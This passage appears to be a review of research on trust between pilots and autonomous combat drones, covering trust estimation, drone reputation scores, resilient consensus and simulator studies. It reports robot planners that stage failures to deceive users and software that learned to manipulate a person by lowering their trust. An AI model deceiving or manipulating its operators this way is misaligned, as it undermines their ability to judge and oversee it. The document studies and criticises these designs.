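Asking people about their trust is awkward in the middle of a task. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), participants supervised a simulated search for survivors and reported each change in their trust. The simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting, but a real mission cannot pause. An earlier method, OPTIMo, supplements such reports with behaviour. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), its inputs include whether the robot succeeded at its task and whether the person intervened.

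*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) also uses the trust estimate to choose the robot's next action. Its method is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a way of planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The software holds a probability for each possible level of trust and updates these probabilities after every action.

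An invented example with two levels of trust shows the update. A UCAV labels a vehicle, and the software starts with a 50% probability that the pilot's trust is high. Suppose that a pilot with low trust overrides such a label 60% of the time, and a pilot with high trust 10% of the time. If the pilot lets the label stand, the probability of high trust becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69.

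If the pilot overrides the label, the probability that the pilot's trust is high falls to 0.14. The software then adjusts this probability for the outcome's effect on trust. For example, if the label proves correct and a success turns one low-trust pilot in five into a high-trust one, a probability of 0.69 rises to 0.75. The software uses the adjusted figure to plan its next action.

Chen and colleagues modeled trust on a seven-point scale and fitted the model to data. They showed 222 people online a series of videos in which a robot arm cleared a table. For each object, the person chose whether to let the robot pick it up or to step in, and then rated their trust again. In the model, new trust equals old trust times one constant, plus a second constant and some random variation. The constants depend on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened.

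The table held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and the team scored points for each.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate above which letting the robot try pays | 0% | 67% | 75% |

The last row follows from the points and shows why a person might let a robot they distrust pick up a bottle but stop it from touching the glass.

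The researchers compared their planner with one that took the highest immediate reward and so began with the glass. The trust-based planner moved the bottles first and tried the glass once its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. People intervened significantly less often with this planner. The tests involved 201 people online and 20 working with a real robot.

### Raising trust to get compliance

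In those tests the robot always succeeded, so every intervention was a mistake. The participants under-trusted the robot, and the planner corrected this by letting them see it work. A UCAV could offer the same benefit by starting with tasks where an error would do little harm.

The same technique also works on people who are right to be wary. Suppose the designers believe the robot will lift the glass successfully 95% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. By the designers' figure, each attempt gains 2.4 points on average, but it actually loses 1.8. The planner would still use the bottles to build up trust. Like the designers, the user would then over-trust the robot and let it try to lift the glass when they should have stopped it.

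With UCAVs, the equivalent would be a run of easy identifications in clear weather before a doubtful one in dust. The pilot's trust would be based on real successes, but those successes would be weak evidence that identifications in dust are reliable. Rewarding the planner whenever the pilot complies would not lead it to warn the pilot about this.

Chen and colleagues found that raising trust as far as possible does not always give the best performance, and they do not recommend it. Their model can also lower trust. When the robot is likely to drop the glass and the person trusts it too much, the planner makes the robot fail with the bottles on purpose, so that the person will step in when the robot reaches for the glass.

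This improves calibration by deceiving the user, and the model is based on the assumption that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. It would be a poor method for an armed drone, because staged errors would mislead the pilot about the drone's reliability, and a pilot who discovered them might assume a real error was also staged. The researchers used it partly because their robot arm could not speak, but a UCAV can display a warning that its classifications are poor in dust.

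*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes a simulation in which a robot's software learned to manipulate a person by deliberately lowering their trust. The software assumed that a person with low trust would do the opposite of whatever the robot recommended, and it exploited that reaction. The paper's remedy is an additional reward for gaining trust. This removes the incentive to lower trust, but on its own it could encourage over-trust.

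A better target would be the gap between the pilot's estimated trust and the UCAV's measured reliability. If trust is too high, the system could require the pilot's consent for actions the pilot could previously only veto, or show the pilot the UCAV's recent errors. If trust is too low, it could show the pilot cases the UCAV got right. The software has to estimate trust correctly from what the pilot does.

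### What Army aviators delegated

Inferring trust from behaviour makes sense only if trust has a substantial effect on behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested for this effect in 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and answer communications all at once on a computer, but could hand any of these tasks to automation. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

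Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another on their trust in this automation. The researchers recorded delegation (switching on the automation unprompted) and compliance (switching it on after a prompt). Prompts appeared when performance on a task dropped. The researchers also measured reliance as how long the automation was on.

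Neither trust score predicted any of the three. Delegation varied widely by task. Across 68 trials, aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no detectable difference to how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have regarded both levels as good enough. Using the automation improved their scores by about one point for every additional 10% of the time it was on. But it did not make the work feel lighter, perhaps because they kept checking it.

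These results do not rule out an effect of trust. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, especially for trust as measured by the general questionnaire, which each person answered only once. The later questionnaire asked about the automation as a whole, while the aviators decided about each task separately. An aviator might trust the automation with tracking but not with the radio, and a single score would not show that. The trials were also short, and nobody's life was at risk.

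Even so, the study is a serious problem for software that treats compliance as a sign of trust. In the invented example, the probability of high trust rose from 50% to 69% when the pilot let a label stand. That calculation assumed a distrustful pilot would often object. If a busy pilot overrides only 10% of labels whatever their level of trust, letting a label stand is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Software that ignored workload would raise its estimate of an overloaded pilot's trust, and might take on more decisions when the pilot was least able to check them.

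The POMDP could treat both workload and trust as part of the situation. Designers would then need a good measure of workload and enough data to separate its effects from those of trust. Until they have both, it seems safer to base the level of autonomy on the UCAV's tested reliability at the task than on an estimate of the pilot's trust.

Aviators in the study also left the automation on for longer when they had chosen it themselves than when they had responded to a prompt. This supports letting pilots start the handover, though a pilot who leaves automation on for longer may also be slower to notice that it has failed.

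### Letting the operator change the priorities

The rules described so far depend on values that a designer chose before the mission, such as how harmful a delay would be. New orders can make those values wrong. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) gave operators a way to change the software's objectives.

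In this study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 30 people each supervised four simulated vehicles: two scouting aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. Planning software divided the work among the vehicles. Its possible priorities were covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten participants used a planner with fixed priorities, ten could select one priority at a time, and ten could select any combination.

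The researchers let only the operator identify a target as hostile or approve a weapon launch. If the operator had not selected a priority, the planner normally still gave it a small weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which got a weight of zero, so the planner could not schedule a strike unless the operator had selected that priority.

Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the rules of engagement changed every five minutes. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the three groups. Participants who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the others and rated their own confidence and performance highest, but they were no more satisfied with the planner's proposals. One of them complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

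People who could select only one priority at a time found the most targets in the opening minutes, when the orders put searching first. But they had to switch priorities 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 for those who could combine them. Three people in the single-priority group also destroyed hostile targets while the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other two groups did.

Three people are too few to establish that the interface was the cause. If three careless participants were randomly assigned to three groups of ten, all three would land in the same group about 9% of the time. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inexperience, poor training or the design. Most participants were students, and only one had military experience.

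Still, the violations show the limits of leaving the decision to fire to a person. The software could not have launched those weapons alone, and in each case a human operator approved a strike that the current orders prohibited. A designer could make the software block any launch that breaks the rules of engagement, even when the operator approves it, but the software would then need a correct and up-to-date version of the rules.

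### STAR-SKY and takeovers that the pilot can refuse

In a newer project, control moves between the pilot and the software during flight. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a simulator for testing these transfers. The team includes researchers from the defence company Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force's research laboratory. In the simulator, the user flies a Rafale fighter, strikes several ground targets, refuels in the air, avoids missiles and uses information from a drone.

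The pilot study compared flying without assistance, with an autopilot that participants could switch on themselves, and with an AI system that recommended taking over the aircraft's altitude and heading. Participants could accept or reject the recommendation.

| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommends takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Strikes missed | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
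| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Most of the improvement in performance came from having an autopilot at all, and the AI recommendations added a further 7.5 percentage points. The most interesting result is the rise in alertness, because automation often makes people less attentive.

All of this is provisional, partly because Paul and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. They list the sessions as no assistance, autopilot and AI, then the same three again, all with the same mission. If participants flew them in that order, practice alone would tend to produce the pattern in the table. The paper also does not report how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations or whether any were wrong, so the data cannot show whether people relied on the system too much or too little.

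The AI in the study controlled only altitude and heading, but Paul and colleagues say that the planned system may bypass the pilot's choice and take direct control when there is too little time for a human decision. They also say that rules of engagement may bar the AI from some functions. Under the stopping rule, an emergency is a case in which the harm from delay rises so steeply that the best waiting time is close to zero. Acting at once may well be right for avoiding a missile, but the software would also have to judge whether there was an emergency. A false alarm would remove the pilot's chance to decide, just as an inflated Qa does.

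## Trust between the aircraft

UCAVs also have to rely on one another. Suppose UCAV 2 labels a vehicle a missile launcher, and the vehicle then drives behind a ridge where only UCAV 3 can follow it. UCAV 3's software must decide how much weight to give the label. If the team needs a second look, the software must also decide whether UCAV 2 is suitable to take it.

*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) defines one agent's trust in another as a belief about how well the other will do a particular task in a particular environment. Between UCAVs, software computes this belief as a number, usually from past results. Like a pilot's trust, it can be too high or too low.

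In other ways, a UCAV's trust in a teammate is quite unlike a pilot's trust. A pilot may rely on a drone more or less than they trust it, whereas software relies on a teammate exactly as much as its rules specify. Engineers can read the software's trust score directly instead of inferring it from questionnaires. A pilot's trust in one drone can also affect their trust in the others, but one UCAV's errors change another's score only if the designer has linked the two.

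Some designs assign tasks based on what each drone reports about itself. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), a drone with a fault broadcasts its condition, and the swarm moves it to a less critical job such as relaying radio messages. This works for faults the drone can detect. But a UCAV that mistakes lorries for launchers will report that it is healthy, so its teammates need other evidence of its reliability.

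### Reputation scores

One source of evidence is the aircraft's record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, devised a score for buyers and sellers in online markets, and engineers have since applied it to drones. An aircraft with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones scores

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming, before any reports arrive, that every level of reliability is equally likely. An aircraft with no reports therefore scores 0.5, and one good report raises this to 0.67. With 18 good reports out of 20, the score is 19/22, or 0.86. With 180 out of 200, it is 0.90.

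Teammates can pool their records by adding them. If UCAV 1 has counted 18 good and 2 bad reports from UCAV 2, and UCAV 3 has counted 6 good and 4 bad, the joint score is (24 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 0.78. Jøsang and Ismail require the records to be independent. If UCAV 3's ten reports include some of UCAV 1's twenty, the team counts those reports twice and overstates the certainty of the score.

A long record can also hide a new fault. A UCAV with 18 good reports out of 20 would have to send 17 wrong ones in a row before its score fell below 0.5. Giving old reports less weight reduces this delay. If each new report cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a UCAV that has long been right nine times in ten drops below 0.5 after six wrong reports. But this discards good evidence too, and at this setting even a UCAV that is always right cannot score above 0.92. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated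 Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) instead reduces the weight of reports as time passes, so that a compromised drone loses trust and a repaired one can regain it.

The formula does not specify who decides whether a report was good. In *Real-time Framework for Trust Monitoring in a Network of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020), a central unit checks the results instead of relying on the drone's own report. For example, it checks whether a drone's images cover the whole area it had to survey. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes mixing small test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given point, with the real ones. A flying test like this uses few resources, but it doesn't measure how well a drone classifies what it sees.

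If members rate one another, dishonest ones can collude. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. In *UAV Marketplace Simulation Tool for BVLOS Operations* (2025), compromised drones also gave one another high scores, which misled two reputation algorithms. One partial defence is to give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. A UCAV would then earn little credit for a run of easy identifications in clear weather.

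### Tests with simulated teams

In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran 2,350 simulated missions, mostly with eight drones exploring a building, forest or tunnel. One compromised drone sent messages under several invented identities. These fake teammates claimed areas to explore and reported walls that did not exist. When the team had no defence, eight fake teammates left 25% of the space unexplored on average, and 45% in offices.

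In the simplest defence, each drone compared a teammate's reports with what it later saw itself. The comparison used the same statistics as the reputation score, but considered the spread of likely error rates as well as the average. A drone excluded a teammate only when it calculated a probability above 99% that more than 2% of the teammate's data was wrong. This restored exploration to more than 99%, but when the fakes' reports were plausible, each honest drone's map still contained between 3,000 and 4,800 false cells (small blocks of space).

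Under a stricter rule, drones ignored any teammate until they or two trusted drones had seen its body where it claimed to be. False cells then fell to about 60 per map, the same as with no attacker. Two compromised drones working together still left 1,386 false cells per map, most likely because each vouched for the other's fake teammates.

With no attacker present, the strict rule slowed the team down a little. Drones using it took 155 seconds to explore 90% of a map, compared with 134 seconds for drones that accepted everything their teammates reported. In all the missions, drones wrongly stopped trusting an honest teammate only twice. These are good results, but a mapping drone can soon check for itself whether a reported wall is there. A UCAV may not find out whether a vehicle was a launcher until after the strike, and it may never find out.

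Under-trust was a bigger problem in the simulations in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), where teams of 5 to 20 robots reported objects to one another. The paper compared a plain reputation score with a neural network trained to weigh agreements and contradictions, using the same evidence for both.

| | Plain score: honest robots kept | Plain score: kept robots that were honest | Trained method: honest robots kept | Trained method: kept robots that were honest |
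|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 15% dishonest | 79% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| About 15% dishonest, and cautious | 87% | 89% | 93% | 87% |
| Roughly 40% dishonest | 49% | 74% | 86% | 89% |

The plain score rejected a fifth of the honest robots in the first case and half of them in the last. It counted every contradiction against a robot, even one from a dishonest robot, so honest robots with dishonest neighbours scored poorly.

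The cautious robots in the middle row mostly backed false objects that their neighbours already seemed to support. Neither method was good at identifying these robots, since trusting every robot would have scored 85% in the last column. But 97% of the objects that the trained method accepted were real, compared with 88% for trusting every robot. Even if a team doesn't know which aircraft is lying, it can still doubt a particular report of a launcher. This is a good reason to score reports separately from the aircraft that send them, as *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) also does.

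### Resilient consensus

A reputation takes time to build. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a method that needs no record at all. It lets a team agree on a number, such as a position or a time, while up to *F* members send wrong values. In each round, every aircraft does the following:

1. It collects the values of its neighbours, meaning the aircraft it can hear.
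2. Of the values above its own, it discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages what is left with its own value.

Suppose four UCAVs estimate how many seconds the vehicle needs to reach the town. Three estimate 58, 60 and 62, and the fourth has a fault and keeps sending 300. A plain average is 120, so the pilot would think there was twice as much time as there really is. With *F* = 1, the UCAV at 60 discards 300 and 58 and moves to 61. The other two also discard the 300, and after a few rounds all three settle at about 61.

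If most of the aircraft are sound, the method guarantees that the sound aircraft's values stay within the range of their starting values, here 58 to 62. A team of *n* can therefore tolerate at most *F* = (*n* − 1)/2 faulty aircraft, rounded down, which is one in a team of four and two in a team of five.

They also need enough radio links. An aircraft may discard *F* values from outside its own group, so it needs at least *F* + 1 neighbours there to be sure that one gets through. LeBlanc and colleagues show that, with a fixed network and faulty members that send everyone the same value, the method works if and only if the network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust. This means that for any two groups of aircraft with no member in common, either every aircraft in one of the groups has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its group, or at least *F* + 1 aircraft in the two groups together do.

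A network can look well connected and still fail to reach agreement. In one example, eight members form two groups of four. Each member receives values from everyone in its own group and from two members of the other. If the groups start with different values and *F* is 2, every member discards both outside values as extreme, so the groups never agree even though no member is faulty.

The exact condition is hard to check in flight. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, prove that it is enough for each sound robot to have *F* + *n*/2 neighbours, with *n*/2 rounded down. For four UCAVs with one faulty member, that means three neighbours, so every aircraft must hear all the others. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because four UCAVs still meet the exact condition with one of their six links missing, but not with two. For 20 aircraft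 with two faulty members, the rule requires 12 neighbours each. In *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020), a simulated formation of that size stayed together while two members kept sending false positions.

Hills and jamming can easily break two links in a team of four. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes methods that need fewer links because they use physical evidence of who is sending a message. Flight tests are also scarce in this field. *SwarmRaft* (2025) describes a method in which drones vote to detect faulty or falsified positions. The method improved accuracy in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on physical drones to future work.

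### When agreement misleads

Discarding extreme values protects a team from a faulty minority. It does nothing about an error that most of the team shares.

Suppose three UCAVs classify vehicles as launchers or lorries, which are equally common, and each UCAV is right 90% of the time. All three give the same answer for one vehicle. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. The chance that the agreed answer is wrong is therefore 0.001/0.730, or 1 in 730. But if all their errors come from the same software fault, they are always right or wrong together, and the chance is 1 in 10, the same as for a single aircraft.

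Real teams probably fall in between. The middle row of this table assumes that a shared fault misleads every aircraft on 2% of vehicles and that their other errors are independent. Each aircraft is still right 90% of the time.

| Source of the errors | Chance of error when three agree | Chance of error when ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 730 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| A fifth from a shared fault | 1 in 38 | 1 in 22 |
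| All from a shared fault | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, unanimous agreement among ten aircraft is less reassuring than among three. If ten independent classifiers are each right about 90% of the time, at least one will usually disagree, so complete agreement is a sign of a shared fault.

Reports of a target are more likely to be wrong when targets are rare. If only one vehicle in ten is a launcher and all three UCAVs report one, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 82 if their errors are independent and 1 in 2 if a shared fault makes them always err together.

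A shared fault also corrupts reputation scores if the team judges each drone by whether it agrees with the group's answer. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, simulated 500 drones that reported whether a target was present and tended to copy their neighbours. Between 23% and 47% of the drones were compromised. When the compromised drones falsified 30% of their reports, majority voting and the beta score were both right more than 99% of the time, but at 80% both were right less than 0.5% of the time. Once the majority was wrong, drones that reported correctly lost reputation and those that repeated the error gained it.

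The model in this study is extreme, so its percentages may not carry over to real teams. Its normal drones can learn to report the opposite of what they sense, and even with no attackers, copying alone makes a majority vote no better than chance. The circular scoring, however, would cause trouble in any team whose majority was wrong. Ren and colleagues avoided the collapse by predicting how errors would spread, which requires rough estimates of how many drones are compromised and how often they send false reports.

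Another solution is to check the scores against something outside the team. In *DASH* (2025), a design for ground robots, a command centre compares the software's classification of an image with a human analyst's. This would catch a shared software fault, as long as the analyst judges the image before seeing the machine's label.

### What the pilot sees

The cockpit display may reduce all this to a single line, such as "launcher, 99.9% certain." That figure is correct for three agreeing aircraft if their errors are independent, but if they share a fault, the true figure is 90%. In that case, a pilot who would be right 95% of the time after studying the picture should keep the decision, but will probably delegate it because the display shows a higher figure. The over-trust is in the software, as it is with a badly set stopping rule, and a pilot who believes the display cannot notice it.

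Different sensors or software would help more than extra aircraft. When two UCAVs with independent errors agree, they are wrong 1 time in 82, far less often than any number of identical ones with a fully shared fault. But the two will disagree about 18% of the time, and someone has to settle those cases. Different equipment can also still produce related errors, since dust can spoil two kinds of sensor at once, and two classifiers may have been trained on the same images.

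The team's software must also allow for cases where one aircraft is right and the rest are wrong. If three UCAVs use cameras and the fourth uses radar, a decoy could fool all the cameras but not the radar. Resilient consensus could then discard the radar aircraft's correct estimate as extreme, and a reputation score based on agreement would fall. When different kinds of sensor disagree, showing the pilot the disagreement would be safer than letting the majority settle it.

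The display has to keep each aircraft's evidence separate. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes software that does not combine stale or conflicting evidence and makes every mission traceable to the observations behind it. A display could use such records to show which aircraft saw the vehicle and which only repeated another aircraft's report. A pilot with a minute to decide cannot study four pictures but can quickly read a short note such as "three aircraft, one type of sensor".

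Scores should also be specific to a task. Suppose UCAV 2 has reached the right place on all 50 of its flights but has classified only 12 of 20 vehicles correctly. Its combined score is 63/72, or 0.88, while its classification score is 13/22, or 0.59. UCAV 3 should use the classification score when deciding what to do about the vehicle behind the ridge. Dividing the record further, by weather or type of target, makes each score more relevant but bases it on fewer cases. Three correct classifications out of three in dust give a score of 0.80, although an aircraft that was only guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The pilot therefore needs to see the number of cases next to the score.

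## Simulator experiments on pilots' trust in drone teams

An explanation such as "three aircraft, one type of sensor" is worth displaying only if it helps pilots make better decisions. Since the 2010s, researchers have tested such explanations on people commanding simulated teams of uncrewed vehicles. Software recommends actions for the vehicles, and the researchers make some of the recommendations wrong.

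### Explaining a recommendation

In this research, transparency means how much information the software gives about a recommendation. Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues divided it into three levels, each including the ones before it. The last column applies the levels to the earlier missile launcher example.

| Level | What the software discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
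| 1 | Its goal and its plan | Send UCAV 3 to attack the vehicle |
| 2 | Its reasons | UCAV 3 is the closest aircraft with a suitable weapon |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, sometimes with the uncertainties | UCAV 3 will arrive in 40 seconds, but dust may delay it |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested three levels of transparency on people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each level. For every mission, the software offered two plans and recommended one. In three out of eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

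As transparency increased, participants made better use of the recommendations and trusted the software more. Their workload and response times did not rise, although they had more to read. Earlier research had found that explanations improved performance but also slowed people down and added to their workload.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found in two studies that transparency raised trust, but that also showing what the software was uncertain about did not raise it further. This is reassuring, since a list of uncertainties shouldn't make anyone more confident.

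The kind of error the software made probably helped the participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, because they could check the recommendation against outside information, and the explanation gave them more to check. Likewise, a pilot who knows that a friendly patrol is on the bridge could read a planner's reasons and notice that they don't mention the patrol. The same kind of explanation would be less useful if UCAV 2 had mistaken a fuel lorry for a launcher, because the reasons for attacking a launcher would all be sound and the pilot would have to question whether the target was a launcher.

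### Accepting more of everything

An explanation can help a pilot accept right advice, reject wrong advice, or both, and an overall accuracy score does not show which. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles that differed in speed, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them. The software recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. With a fuller explanation, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported a lower workload and more trust.

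However, the paper describes two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues in which transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the software. Most of the benefit of transparency came from people accepting correct advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people who were given more explanation rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

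An invented example shows why this matters for weapons. Out of 100 recommendations to strike, 75 are right and 25 are wrong.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75 | 10 |
| Detailed | 71 of 75 | 12 of 25 | 83 | 13 |

The detailed display raises accuracy by eight percentage points but also leads to three more wrongful strikes. If a wrongful strike counts, as before, as ten times as bad as a missed launcher, the weighted total of these errors rises from 115 to 134.

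The software's reliability seems to affect trust more than its transparency does. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment with about 190 people, trust averaged 3.14 with the more reliable software and 2.30 with the less reliable. Raising transparency from medium to high did not significantly change trust, but it cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and the workload score from 57.6 to 53.0.

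High transparency also helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software, but they still tended to accept the more reliable software's errors, perhaps because they had stopped reading the explanations closely. This is a problem for designers, because a UCAV that is nearly always right gives its pilot little reason to study the explanation on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

Designers might instead have the software show a confidence level with each recommendation. Half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the software was rated "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall effect on how accurately they used the advice. They rejected more advice when the stated confidence was lower, both right and wrong. The review describes a similar pattern in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, who gave pilots advice about ice on their aircraft. Compared with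 pilots who saw only the system's overall reliability, those who saw a changing confidence level were less prone to automation bias, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

### One faulty drone among four

A pilot also judges each drone by how it behaves, and one drone's mistakes may affect the pilot's opinion of the others. Psychologists call it the pull-down effect when one machine's mistakes reduce people's trust in other machines that are reliable.

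In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice reported that when one automated aid was unreliable, people also relied less on a second aid, even if it was perfect. Rice, Winter and colleagues describe the set-up in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, which was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could agree with it or ignore it.

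The sample was small and came from one university. There were only two gauges, so the faulty aid made up half the system. In later experiments, Rice and Geels found the effect with four gauges, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark found it with eight, only one of which had an unreliable aid. False alarms caused a stronger effect than misses did.

Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans online to imagine an airline flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and these people had less trust in the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and even the video screens. A second survey, about a rental car with a faulty fuel light, gave similar results. In both surveys, the people who said they felt most negative when automation fails lost the most trust.

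It's less clear that the airline passengers were making a mistake. Faulty oxygen masks are some evidence of poor maintenance, and the passengers knew nothing else about the aircraft. But participants in the gauge experiments could see the good aids working.

The same question arises with drones that share software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a team's classification software is poor, in which case each UCAV is right 60% of the time. Otherwise each is right 95% of the time. The pilot should start by expecting about 92% accuracy. If UCAV 2 then misclassifies a vehicle, the probability that the software is poor rises to

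(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.47,

and the pilot should expect only about 79% accuracy from the other three. A pilot who kept trusting them at 92% would be over-trusting them. If the other aircraft ran unrelated software, 92% would still be correct, and losing trust in them would be under-trust.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether the pull-down effect occurs in fighter pilots. Mator and Piper presented the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while the team was still collecting data. The team planned for 16 experienced pilots, and 13 took part in the published study.

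Each pilot flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator alongside four Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). In two scenarios, all four CCAs behaved properly. In the other four, one CCA lagged behind its place in the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the problem, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one CCA to strike a high-value ground target, then rated trust and mental workload on seven-point scales.

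Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, writes that the faulty CCA did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. The pilots could tell the unreliable aircraft from the reliable ones. They reported a significantly higher workload for the unreliable one and less workload for aircraft they trusted more.

With only 13 pilots, the experiment could reveal a large effect but could not rule out a moderate one. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a sample of 13 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the true average change were half a standard deviation, the researchers would miss it about six times in ten. Each pilot made 24 observations, 312 in all, but repeated ratings from one pilot do not show how other pilots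 would react. Lyons told Dolan that the experiment was "just one study, with a pretty small sample size" and needed replication.

The study therefore makes it unlikely that one lagging aircraft ruins a typical fighter pilot's trust in a whole formation, but it doesn't rule out the pull-down effect in pilots. It also doesn't show that experience protected them, because the researchers did not test novices in the same scenarios. The fault differed from those in the gauge experiments because pilots could see which aircraft was lagging, and the problem was soon corrected without their help. A wrong target label would be harder to notice and would raise more doubt about other aircraft with the same software.

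A pilot's choice of strike aircraft is also a limited test of trust, because it shows which CCA the pilot preferred but not whether the pilot would have preferred to use none. A pilot with one faulty CCA and three good ones can pick a good one even if the fault has made the pilot slightly warier of all four.

In some scenarios the researchers gave the CCAs two identities, "SNAKE" and "LION", and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether mixing types would keep distrust from spreading. Mixing them made no detectable difference to the pilots' attitudes or choices. Lyons said this was a surprise, and thought the scenario may have given pilots too little reason to care about the types. That seems likely, since either type could fly in formation and attack the target. In an operational team, a pilot could tell from the type which aircraft might share a fault, so pilots would sometimes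 need to extend their distrust of one aircraft to others of its type.

### Good and bad advice in an F-16 simulator

The lagging CCA gave no advice, so the experiment could not show how pilots respond when drones misidentify targets. Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied this in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, using 28 people in an F-16 simulator. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and half had almost no flying experience.

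Participants commanded four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit, in missions to suppress enemy air defences. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five radar emitters, some of them decoys. The software combined the CCAs' sensor readings into a confidence score for each emitter. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could open the individual readings to check the score. After they attacked an emitter or dismissed it as a decoy, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

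Each participant flew four missions, with different patterns of good and bad recommendations. In two of the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet whenever they liked, and the scale blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

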